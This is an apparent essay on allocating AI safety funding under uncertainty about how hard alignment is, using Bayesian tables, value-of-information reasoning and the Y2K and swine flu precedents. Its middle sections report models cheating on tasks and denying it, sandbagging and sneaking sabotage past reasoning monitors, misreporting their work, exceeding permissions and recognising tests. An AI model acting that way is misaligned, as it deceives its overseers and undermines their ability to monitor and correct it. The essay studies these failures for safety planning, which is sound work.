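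Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that simple methods for supervising stronger models had worked better than he expected. But he also said, "Once the models are qualitatively very superhuman, lots of stuff starts breaking down."

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes that each generation of AI should align a slightly more capable successor, so that nobody has to align a vastly superior system directly. An agent that people trust with year-long research tasks could train one for two-year tasks. It might give its successor forecasting questions about past events, withhold the answers, and use them to grade work that it could not have done itself.

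A commenter replied that Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour. A program can often detect such cheating, but nobody has a similar check for whether a change to an AI system will make its successor more obedient. The proposal depends on the first system being trustworthy, which is harder to assume after the cheating and denials of 2026. If a later step required a new method of supervision, success would mean that researchers had solved a hard case, and someone would have had to fund that research.

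### Three versions of Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, though. The model had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to write anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. These results mostly show what Astra can do when told to, and OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules overall.

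This still weakens Garriga-Alonso's best argument, which depends on models being unable to hide their plans. If Astra's reasoning contains no takeover plans, that is weaker evidence that the model has none than it would be for an earlier model.

Model design may cause a further decline. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Monitoring is one of the basic measures, so a design that makes reasoning unreadable could make safety hard where it would otherwise have been easy.

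OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and went beyond what it had permission to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to give up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while staying within its limits.

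The episode is only slightly more likely in the hard case, because although alignment got worse as capability improved, ordinary testing caught the problem and the company acted on it.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, quotes the company's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a fault similar to but milder than the one that had helped to stop GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some of them it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. The commentary argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. That may be too strong, since a more capable model that behaves no worse is some achievement, but the scores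 are less reliable than they were.

### Why good test results are weak evidence

GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list, and it is also the model that OpenAI found more aware of tests. To illustrate why this matters with invented numbers, suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does, while an aligned model always behaves well. A company thinks its model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and the model then passes 100 tests.

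| Share of tests a misaligned model recognises | Its chance of passing all 100 | Probability that the model is aligned, after 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 99% |
| Half | 8% | 93% |
| 90% | 61% | 62% |
| 99% | 95% | 51% |

A perfect test record nearly settles the question if the model never recognises that it is being tested, but provides almost no evidence if the model recognises tests 99% of the time. In that case, running more tests of the same kind would help only slowly.

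A model's awareness that it is being tested can make bad results misleading too. Anthropic rebuilt the situation in which Mythos 5 had published its malicious software, and the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%, but only after stating that the environment was a simulation, which it was. They might be more careful with a real system, or they might convince themselves that it is also a simulation, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

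Anthropic also admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. This weakens Leike's case, which relies heavily on audits, though Anthropic has since found that more alignment training reduces the biased reasoning involved.

Even perfect tests of today's models would leave some doubt, because alignment may get harder as models improve. Suppose a funder sees a 50% chance that alignment is easy, a 25% chance that it is hard in a way that should already be causing visible trouble, and a 25% chance that it is hard but causes trouble only in much more capable models. The chance of good behaviour today is 90% in the first and third cases, but only 20% in the second.

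After seeing good behaviour, the funder should raise the probability of the easy case to 62%. The probability of the early-trouble case falls to 7%, and that of the late-trouble case rises to 31%. More good behaviour of the same kind can never raise the probability of the easy case above 67%, because such behaviour is equally likely whether the problem is easy or becomes hard later.

Given these limits, a funder might judge the main observations as follows. The percentages are rough judgements, and others would choose different ones.

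| Observation | Chance in the easy case | Chance in the hard case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's audit results improved during 2025 | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Readable reasoning contained no takeover plans | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Automated researchers reduced ten known faults | 80% | 70% | 1.1 |
| The best developers' models rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests | 80% | 60% | 1.3 |
| Most models that cheated in UK tests denied it | 40% | 60% | 0.7 |
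| Audits gave no warning about Mythos 5 | 40% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor | 50% | 70% | 0.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra became more capable but less obedient | 50% | 60% | 0.8 |

A funder who started with a 50% probability that basic measures suffice and knew only the top two rows, roughly the evidence available in January 2026, would have reached 71%. Using all eight rows lowers the probability to 49%. This result is sensitive to the assumed likelihoods. If the audits were equally likely to fail whether or not basic measures suffice, the probability is 59%, and if the improvement in 2025 was equally likely either way, it is 38%. The calculation also treats the observations as independent, although several reflect the same growth in capability.

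### What the published probabilities refer to

People who follow this evidence closely give very different numbers, partly because they are answering different questions.

| Source | Probability | Of what | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | 5–8% | Human extinction caused by AI | No further progress on alignment |
| Greenblatt | 7% | Existential catastrophe from misalignment | Political will for international coordination, and heavy investment in safety |
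| The steam-engine post | 10% | Extinction caused by misaligned AI | Alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence |
| Robins | 17.42% | "Doom" | An overall estimate |
| Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | An overall estimate |
| *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* | 10–90% | AI takeover | The range that the pessimists' arguments allow, in its author's view |

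Dalrymple and Greenblatt give nearly the same figure but disagree a good deal. Dalrymple expects a risk of 5–8% even if alignment research achieves nothing more. Greenblatt thinks the world could reduce the risk to about 7% if it tried very hard, so he must expect a higher risk if it tries less hard.

None of these figures is a probability that basic measures suffice. If Dalrymple's 8% came entirely from the hard case, and the hard case led to extinction half the time, the hard case would have a probability of 16%. That probability would be 80% if the hard case led to extinction only a tenth of the time.

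Hubinger's estimates come closer, because they concern ways in which training could go catastrophically wrong. If his three dangers are independent and his two older figures still hold, the chance that at least one danger is real is between 29% and 39%. This range leaves out the separate problem of supervising systems that people no longer understand. Basic measures might still be enough to deal with some of the three dangers.

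## Choosing before the answer is known

A funder who started at even odds would still be close to even odds after seeing the evidence available by late 2026. Whatever the funder picks may turn out to be wrong, but paying for better evidence before committing the whole budget makes a mistake less likely.

### What an answer would be worth

Most alignment researchers are trying to find out how to align AI systems, but some people think it is more urgent to find out how difficult that will be. If basic measures suffice, a convincing answer would free money and researchers for other problems. If they don't, and dangerous systems are only a few years away, there may be no time to solve the problem, but the answer could help persuade governments to stop AI development. Showing that the problem is hard may also be much easier than solving it.

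Researchers could build a small model with a hidden goal and check whether ordinary training removes it. They could deliberately supervise a model badly and measure how its behaviour changes as it becomes more capable. Optimists and pessimists could also look for experiments whose results they predict differently, although past attempts to find any have mostly failed.

The value of information is how much better a decision becomes, on average, if people learn something before they make it. We can calculate it for the invented foundation. Its options A (mostly advanced alignment research), B (balanced) and C (mostly other problems) were worth 80, 88 and 92 in the easy case and 50, 42 and 20 in the hard case. If the two cases are equally likely, A and B tie for the highest expected value, at 65.

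A foundation that knew the answer would pick C in the easy case and A in the hard case, for an average of 71, so perfect knowledge adds 6 points. Real tests make mistakes, so the table also includes a test that is right 80% of the time in both cases, and a lopsided test that reports "easy" every time in the easy case and 80% of the time in the hard case.

| Test | Result | Chance of this result | Probability of the easy case afterwards | Best option and its value |
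|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | "Easy" | 50% | 100% | C, 92 |
| Perfect | "Hard" | 50% | 0% | A, 50 |
| Right 80% of the time | "Easy" | 50% | 80% | B, 78.8 |
| Right 80% of the time | "Hard" | 50% | 20% | A, 56 |
| Lopsided | "Easy" | 90% | 56% | B, 67.6 |
| Lopsided | "Hard" | 10% | 0% | A, 50 |

Weighting each value by the chance of its result gives 67.4 for the test that is right 80% of the time, so that test adds 2.4 points. The lopsided test gives 65.8 and adds only 0.8.

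The lopsided test resembles an audit of a model that may recognise audits. It helps the foundation only when the result is "hard". The foundation then switches from B to A and gains 8 points, but this happens only a tenth of the time. If the result is "easy", it picks B, which was already as good as any other option. If researchers could cut the share of hard cases that the test labels "easy" from 80% to 40%, the test's value would triple to 2.4 points. Before paying for a test, a funder should therefore ask which result would change the grants and how likely that result is.

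In this table, perfect knowledge is worth at most 6 points. If the easy case has a probability of 0.9, it is worth 3 points. This is also the smallest expected regret at that probability, because someone who knows the answer has no regret.

Knowledge is worth more to someone with more options. If the long halt is available, and is worth 40 in the easy case and 60 in the hard case, perfect knowledge raises the expected value from 65 to 76. This makes research on difficulty more valuable to governments than to foundations, provided governments would act on the answer.

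Whether such research is the most valuable kind depends on whether anyone can detect the difficulty in time. If trouble starts only in systems far more capable than today's, even a well-designed experiment on a small model may miss it. There is a good case for experiments that could reveal problems, but little case for more audits of the kind that models already pass.

### What failed research can teach

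People can also learn about difficulty from failed research, but a failure may mean either that the approach was wrong or that the problem just needs more work. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, works out how someone should search when they can't tell which. In the model, each approach is either valid or flawed, nobody can see which, and a valid approach succeeds sooner on some problems than on others.

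Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team tries to detect hidden goals in AI systems. Its approach has a 50% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be quick or slow to solve. A valid approach has an 80% chance of succeeding within a year if the problem is quick and a 20% chance if it is slow. After a year without success, the chance that the approach is valid falls to 33%, and the chance that the problem is slow rises to 60%.

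The team then spends a year on a different approach, which also fails. The chance that the problem is slow rises again, to 69%, and the chance that the first approach was valid goes back up, from 33% to 36%, because one year without success is weak evidence against an approach if the problem is slow.

Wu shows that when the difficulty is unknown, the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. Someone who knew the difficulty from the start would never go back. This gives funders a reason to keep good records of failed alignment projects and stay in touch with the people who ran them. But the model assumes that success is obvious when it comes, which may not be true of a method for detecting hidden goals.

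### What it costs to wait

A foundation that waits for evidence will start late if the hard case is true. Suppose waiting does no harm in the easy case but lowers the value of every option in the hard case by the same amount. At even odds, waiting for a perfect answer is worthwhile if that amount is less than 12 points. The limit is 4.8 points for the test that is right 80% of the time, and 1.6 for the lopsided test. It rarely makes sense to delay a whole programme for a weak test.

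The foundation could also start the work that would suffer most from delay and postpone the rest. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gives reasons for doing some work early and some late. The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing distant problems clearly. Someone who spends ten years on one part of AI safety may find that another part mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. They could have achieved more by starting later, with better information.

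But some early work has lasting effects. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner helps more. A person who learns a skill early can use it for longer. Ord thinks that an early hour spent persuading others to join could plausibly produce a hundred hours of work later. He guessed that specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much.

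Ord's last reason for starting early is serial depth. Builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, and extra workers can't change that. Deep research may also need many steps in sequence. He was least sure of this reason, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

The case for delay has weakened since then. In 2014 Ord relied on surveys suggesting that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), his median date for AI that could transform the world is 2038. Researchers can now also study systems that may resemble the dangerous ones, so nearsightedness is less of a problem.

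He is still very uncertain, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. He compares the problem to that of a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now, but it should also start building earthworks that could divert the lava, because those take longer.

### What has to start now

Outside audits are one of the measures that take a long time to set up. Legislators have to pass a law, somebody has to write the standards, and auditors have to learn the job before they can find much. A shortage of trained people could delay audits for years even if money were plentiful.

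Methods for checking that other countries are complying with a halt could also take a long time to develop. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union proved to each other that they were giving up bombers by sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces where spy planes could see them. He thinks people came up with this only after long thought, whereas many who call an AI agreement impossible to verify have considered the problem for less than a day. If the hard case is true, a government that waits for convincing evidence before looking for methods may find them too late.

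Theory that has to be worked out step by step is another candidate for starting early, because AI assistants may speed up each step but the steps must still be done in order. Fixes for particular faults in current models can usually wait, because developers may replace the design and automated researchers can already search for such fixes cheaply. A foundation can also wait to increase alignment grants substantially until the field has enough people to use the money well.

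The risk that a long project will finish too late is a weaker objection than it seems. *Broad Timelines* gives the example of a book that takes about five years to have an effect. Ord sees a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, which would reduce the book's expected value by 20%. On the shorter forecast that the essay attributes to Daniel Kokotajlo, work that finishes by January 2033 has a 37% chance of being in time, and work that finishes four years later has a 24% chance. Starting such a project four years later would therefore reduce its expected value by about a third.

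### Why each doubling may help equally

A funder deciding how much to spend now also needs to estimate how much good extra money does when nobody knows how hard the problem is. Owen Cotton-Barratt offers a way to do this in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*.

His argument assumes, as a simplification, that a problem has a difficulty D and that people solve it completely once they have spent D on it, but not before. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test of whether D is this uncertain, he suggests that no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing it.

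If we plot these beliefs on a scale where every tenfold increase takes up the same space, the curve must be fairly wide. Without specific information about how people will solve the problem, it is also likely to be smooth. Cotton-Barratt therefore treats it as flat between the lowest plausible difficulty, x, and the highest, y. The chance of success by the time people have spent z is the share of that range they have covered:

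chance of success = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Suppose x is $100 million and y is $1 trillion, a range of four tenfold steps. Each step adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion therefore helps as much as going from $100 billion to $200 billion, which costs a hundred times as much. Economists call this logarithmic returns.

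If people have already spent $1 billion without success, they can rule out the lower part of the range. An extra $100 million then adds about 1.4 percentage points. The result doesn't depend much on the upper limit, y, since raising it a thousandfold would only halve the gain.

For alignment, it is also possible that basic measures suffice or that nothing will. When a problem may be impossible, Cotton-Barratt advises multiplying the value of the work by the chance that a solution exists. If a funder gives the easy case a 50% chance and impossibility 10%, research can matter only in the remaining 40%, and the extra $100 million adds about 0.55 points. That is a very large benefit for the money, but it depends on limits chosen for illustration.

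The argument fails when people know more about the difficulty than it assumes. For example, if a slow but certain method exists at a known cost, the probability curve has a spike at that cost. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* adds that returns are logarithmic only if a problem's importance and tractability stay the same as spending grows. Alignment's tractability may well change when researchers get better models to study. Cotton-Barratt stresses in a later post that the value of extra money also depends on what would have happened without it. If companies would have paid for the same research a year later, a foundation's money only makes it happen a year sooner.

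### Preparing for an early deadline

Cotton-Barratt partly disagreed with Ord, reasoning from logarithmic returns to safety work. If AI arrives early, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so each extra year of work matters more. Only people working now can prepare for an early arrival, while future researchers can still prepare for a late one.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put this into a formula. "Soon" meant within 20 years, and "later" meant 20 to 70 years away:

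value of work for "soon" ÷ value of work for "later" = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total work for "later" ÷ total work for "soon")

He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were 0.22 for the probabilities, 1.5 for how relevant present work would be, and 10 for the amount of work. The product is 3.3, so extra work for the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was much less likely.

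The answer changes with the estimates and the model used. One of the five estimates for the amount of work was only 1.4, and with that figure, work for the later scenario is about twice as valuable. In a second model, work done now attracts more work later, and the median estimates favour the later scenario by about half. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that work for one scenario is not far more valuable than work for the other, and that the field might be neglecting the early scenario.

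The same reasoning applies to an early, hard problem in 2026, which is one reason to fund some advanced research now, even though much of it would do more good once we have better information.

### Pushing past what others will do

If a funder can't tell which methods people will need, the obvious response is to support several. Chris Olah's rule is to back useful methods that nobody would otherwise develop, which means pushing past what *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* calls the "present margin of safety research".

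Suppose each of Sammy Martin's ten levels of alignment difficulty is equally likely to be the true one, and companies will develop the methods needed for levels 1 to 3 anyway. An extra grant for level 2 would then achieve nothing. A programme that solved level 4 would raise the chance of having good enough methods from 30% to 40%. If the programme had a one in ten chance of working, it would raise that chance by 1 percentage point on average.

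Replacing deep learning, at level 9, could also make the difference in a tenth of cases. But if that project had a one in a thousand chance of working, it would be worth only 0.01 percentage points. So before making a grant, the funder should ask how likely the method is to work as well as whether it is past the margin. The funder should then switch to something else when companies start paying for the method themselves.

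Martin includes policy as well as research. At the middle levels, he wants governments to make sure that the leading projects have time to apply the harder methods. A better way of supervising AI is little use to a company that doesn't have the three months needed to install it.

A mix of strategies works less well when what helps in one case does harm in the other. Martin warns that strategies which are necessary in an easy scenario could be catastrophic in a hard one. For example, training a stronger model in order to learn from its mistakes is sensible if those mistakes are mild and visible, but reckless otherwise. A company must either train the model or not, so it can't divide this choice between the two cases as a foundation can divide its grants.

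### Using an AI that may be hostile

Once a company has an AI system, though, it can limit what the system sees and does. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) models a designer who wants an AI system's help with a risky decision but doesn't know whether it shares the designer's goals. The designer can restrict the information the system receives and set how often it may act.

The main example is a medical treatment that helps four patients in nine and harms the rest. Given to 900 patients, it would help 400 and harm 500. Each patient helped counts as +1 and each patient harmed as −1. The designer weights the worst possible result at 5/8 and the best at 3/8.

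| Policy | Best result | Worst result | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI sees everything and picks 400 patients | +400 | −400 | −100 |
| AI sees everything and picks 150 patients | +150 | −150 | −37.5 |
| AI sees restricted information and picks 150 patients | +150 | −50 | +25 |

With full information, an aligned system finds the patients who will benefit and a hostile one finds those who will suffer. Reducing the number of patients shrinks the benefit and the harm in the same proportion, so it doesn't improve the trade-off. With the restricted information, a system can identify patients who will clearly benefit, but it can't pick out a group in which fewer than a third would. So at least 50 of the 150 patients a hostile system picks will benefit, which limits the harm.

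Restriction also limits regret. If the system is aligned, the designer scores 250 points less than by trusting it fully. If it is hostile, the designer scores 50 points less than by not using it. Trusting it fully or not using it could each lead to a regret of 400 points.

The best restrictions depend on how many patients would benefit from the treatment. When most would, the designer should allow information that reveals clear harm and restrict information that reveals clear benefit. Fudenberg and Liang also find that a cautious designer should rely on the system mainly when the treatment helps about half of patients. If it helps only one in ten, treating no one is already a good policy, and the system can improve on it only slightly.

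The model includes only fully aligned and fully hostile systems, and it covers a single decision, so the designer never learns from the results. It also assumes that the limits on information hold, but a capable system might use the data it does see to infer what the hospital withheld. Access limits are a basic measure that is useful before anyone knows which case is true. The designer still has to choose how much weight to give the worst result, though, and that choice can be as arbitrary as a guess at the probability.

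### Which work pays in which case

Some kinds of work are useful whether or not basic measures suffice. The table sorts six of them. The ratings are judgements about how useful an extra dollar of funding would be, assuming the work is done well.

| Work | If basic measures suffice | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Security | High: keeps models from thieves and limits misuse | High at first: contains systems and buys time, but may fail against much more capable ones |
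| Incident reporting | High: reveals companies that skip known measures | High: may give early evidence that the measures themselves are failing |
| Outside audits | High: catch lapses that companies miss or ignore | Medium: useful if auditors can detect hidden faults, misleading if they can't |
| Interpretability | Medium: could expose secret loyalties and help to judge AI welfare | High: may reveal goals that a system's behaviour hides |
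| Safeguards against power seizure | High: obedient AI makes a coup easier | Medium: some of the same limits make it harder for an AI system to take control |
| AI welfare | Medium to high, depending on whether the systems have experiences | Low for preventing catastrophe, though suffering would still matter |

Interpretability is the least obvious entry, because its main purpose is to find faults that basic measures miss. But Amodei notes that not understanding what happens inside AI systems also makes it harder to judge whether they are sentient. If alignment turned out to be easy, then, not all of the money spent on interpretability would have been wasted.

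Security and incident reporting look like the safest choices, but they shouldn't necessarily get all the money. Suppose a grant for security is worth 4 points whether AI safety turns out to be easy or hard, while a grant for an advanced method is worth 10 points in the hard case and nothing in the easy case. At even odds, the advanced method has the higher expected value, 5 points against 4. A funder who pays only for work that is useful in both cases will miss grants like this.

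As security and the advanced method each receive more money, the next grant to either will achieve less. At some point the next grant would achieve as much in one as in the other, and a large funder should then divide further money between them. Cotton-Barratt's work on research fields suggests that returns also diminish across a whole field, with benefits growing roughly with the logarithm of resources.

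### One person and the whole field

A person who tries to cover both cases alone may not be very good at either. Suppose a full-time specialist produces 10 units of useful work a year, and someone who divides the year between alignment and preventing coups produces 4 units in each. Two people who both divide their time produce a total of 8 units in each area. If one specialises in alignment and the other in preventing coups, they produce 10 in each. The field as a whole is then better prepared for both cases, even though each person has worked on only one.

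One of the two may later find that the work wasn't needed, even if both chose well. A specialist who expects to be judged only by what turned out to be useful has a reason to avoid work that might prove unnecessary. Cotton-Barratt points out that it is hard to ask people to spend twenty years on work that will very likely look like a waste of time afterwards.

Ord's interview lists "choosing a plan that minimises regret rather than maximises impact" as a mistake. His example is someone who avoids a long project because AI might make it obsolete. If the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative, a 50% chance of obsolescence still leaves it five times as good in expectation. The person may feel like a "chump" if the project does become obsolete, but that doesn't make the choice wrong.

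He objects to felt regret and to plans that guard mainly against the worst disappointment. This objection applies to a researcher who uses minimax regret to plan a career and ends up with a bit of everything. Minimising expected regret avoids the objection because it always gives the same choice as maximising expected value.

Ord wants governments and the safety community to make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date of AI's arrival, while individuals do what suits them best. The same division makes sense for levels of difficulty. A good interpretability researcher should probably stay in interpretability, even if the odds of the easy case rise from 50% to 60%. A student with no special skills yet should pay more attention to the odds and to what the field lacks. Someone with a rare chance to run an audit agency in ten years shouldn't give it up just because AI may arrive sooner.

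This works only if people don't all make the same choice. If most researchers draw the same conclusion from the same evidence, they may all leave alignment or all stay. Each departure might be reasonable, but together they could leave nobody working on the hard case. So people considering leaving need to know what others plan to do. A shared list of neglected projects, with the number of people on each, would help them more than another estimate of the odds that basic measures suffice.

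A small foundation is in much the same position as an individual. If other funders already spend heavily on alignment, it can spend its whole budget on preventing coups and bring the field's overall mix closer to balance. Coefficient Giving cannot rely on others in this way because it expects to provide more than half of the grants that the main funders plan for 2026. Its own mix therefore largely determines the field's, and any case it leaves out may receive almost no funding.

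## Telling an easy problem from a solved one afterwards

Suppose that by 2040 AI systems far more capable than people are in wide use and there has been no catastrophe. Some people will say that alignment was easy and the research was a waste. Others will say that the research is why everyone is still alive. The outcome fits both views, because it can occur in every combination of difficulty and effort and is the expected one in most of them:

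| | Little advanced research | A lot of advanced research |
|---|---|---|
| Basic measures suffice | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Basic measures don't suffice | Catastrophe likely | No catastrophe if the research succeeds |

A foundation that had put most of its budget into advanced research could not work out how much to regret that choice, because it would not know whether the problem had been easy or the research had solved it.

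A good outcome is still some evidence that the problem was easy. Suppose the easy and hard cases were equally likely at the start, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the hard case was 20% with little research and 70% with a lot. If the world did little research and avoided catastrophe, the probability of the easy case rises to 83%. If it did a lot, the probability rises only to 59%, and there is a 29% chance that the extra research prevented a catastrophe. If the research had been certain to succeed, the probability would stay at 50%. So the more effective the research is, the less anyone can learn from a good outcome about whether it was needed.

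Anyone judging afterwards therefore has to look at places where people made less effort, and at what people knew when they made their choices. Two older cases show how much we can learn from each approach.

### The year 2000 computer problem

Early computers had little memory, so programmers often stored years as two digits. In the late 1990s many people feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would read "00" as 1900, causing banks, power stations and aircraft to fail together. Governments and companies spent between $200 billion and $500 billion on repairs, according to *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, and the United States alone spent about $100 billion. Very little went wrong. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* lists a US spy satellite that failed for a few days among the more serious faults.

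In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) argues that most of this money was wasted, and his main evidence is that those who spent little also avoided serious trouble. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only its critical systems. That November, a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did the countries of Eastern Europe, which had done almost nothing.

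Small American firms also got through Y2K with few reported failures, although surveys had found many of them unprepared. The president's council on Y2K replied that firms rarely report faults they fix quickly. Before 2000, over 70% of companies in surveys said they had already had such faults, but the public had noticed hardly any. Quiggin thinks this supports his view that most organisations could have waited for something to break and then fixed it.

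Defenders of the spending say the comparison is unfair. Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that the research company IDC put the cost of the hype at $70 billion worldwide, which would be between 14% and 35% of the total. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's readiness commission, answered that IDC had looked at countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended much less on technology. His objection is fair for Vietnam but weak for Italy, where computers were widely used. Quiggin adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble, because old programs were the most likely to use two-digit years.

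Another defence is that the late starters benefited from work that others had paid for. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) says that being first is expensive, and that the leading countries had good reason to help the rest. Quiggin asks why Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, didn't wait and copy too. One country could have done that, but if every country had waited, there would have been nothing to copy.

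The defenders' best reply is that nobody knew how much work the supposedly idle countries had done. The CFO says that large Italian and Spanish companies did not ignore the problem. Experts quoted in *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* thought they might have underestimated how hard many countries worked in the final months. Many assessments of foreign readiness also relied on scarce or vague data.

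The comparison is good evidence that people spent too much on ordinary systems, such as invoicing, whose work a clerk could do by hand for a few days, but weak evidence about critical systems, because Italy repaired those too. Quiggin himself would have made an exception for a few of them.

Better evidence was available before 1 January 2000. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur in 1999 and 55% in 2000, as programs began to handle later dates. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, published by the U.S. Department of Commerce in November 1999, noted that, by most reports, companies had fixed the problems so far quickly and without much disruption. Quiggin reasons that 2000 should have brought about twice as many critical failures as 1999, and since 1999 had none, none should have been expected in 2000.

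That estimate is too confident. If we should have expected three critical failures in 1999, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none, and we should have expected about five more in 2000. Many organisations had also finished their repairs by then, so the lack of critical failures in 1999 could have been because the problem was easy or because it had been solved. But some organisations entered their 2000 financial year poorly prepared and had no serious trouble either.

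In the blog post *Y2K*, Quiggin recalls that the sceptics predicted in 1999 that nothing much would happen, even to schools, businesses and countries that had made no repairs. They deserve more credit than people who said the same in 2001, because their prediction could still have turned out wrong.

Few people had a reason to find out who was right. A manager who argued for waiting would have taken the blame for any failure, while one who paid for a full repair could always say it had worked. Australia's official 17-page report on the programme did not compare costs with benefits.

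### The swine flu programme of 1976

Early in 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 500,000 Americans. Tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it. By March, searches elsewhere in the United States and abroad had found no other person-to-person spread. President Ford nevertheless announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population, and Congress provided $135 million.

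The epidemic never came. More than 40 million people were vaccinated between October and mid-December, when officials suspended the programme because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that can kill. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study that the next health secretary commissioned, gives the early estimates of the risk as about 1 in 105,000 for the syndrome and 1 in 2 million for death. At those rates, about 380 of the 40 million would have developed the syndrome and 20 would have died. Most of these cases would have been due to the vaccine, since the syndrome seemed to be eleven times as common among people who had received it.

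Nobody can credit the vaccine with preventing a swine flu epidemic. Some states vaccinated 80% of their adults and others no more than 10%, yet in the whole country that autumn, doctors found only one case that they could not trace directly to pigs. The virus didn't spread even in New York City, where few people were vaccinated. Comparing places that made different efforts therefore settles whether the effort prevented a disaster in this case, but only partly settles it for the year 2000 problem.

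A good decision can turn out badly, so whether the officials decided badly depends on what they knew in March 1976. Most of the experts who advised the government's Center for Disease Control (CDC) privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but none said so at the meeting. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote of a "strong possibility" in a memo. Two days after he finished it, the health secretary told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

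Even a 2% chance of a pandemic could have justified vaccination. Counting only deaths, 20 certain deaths from the vaccine are worth accepting if it would save more than 1,000 lives in a pandemic. Reuel Stallones, one of the advisers, reasoned from a table much like the one above, in which public health suffers avoidable harm only if a pandemic arrives and there is no programme. Neustadt and Fineberg call this simplistic. The table omits the people harmed by the vaccine when there is no pandemic, although such harm was always the most likely result of going ahead.

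It also leaves out a third option, making the vaccine and storing it. Another adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make the government stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile instead, and nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had a serious objection to waiting, since a vaccinated person needs two weeks to become immune and flu could spread across a city in that time. Neustadt and Fineberg still think officials should have started production at once and waited for a second outbreak before vaccinating anyone. Their criticism would hold even if the pandemic had come, because it concerns a question the officials could have answered in March.

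### Judging a decision by how it ended

Most people find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose to operate on a man with heart pain. The operation would probably add five years to his life, but it killed 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 if the man lived and −0.05 if he died, although they knew the odds, which were the same in both versions. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points.

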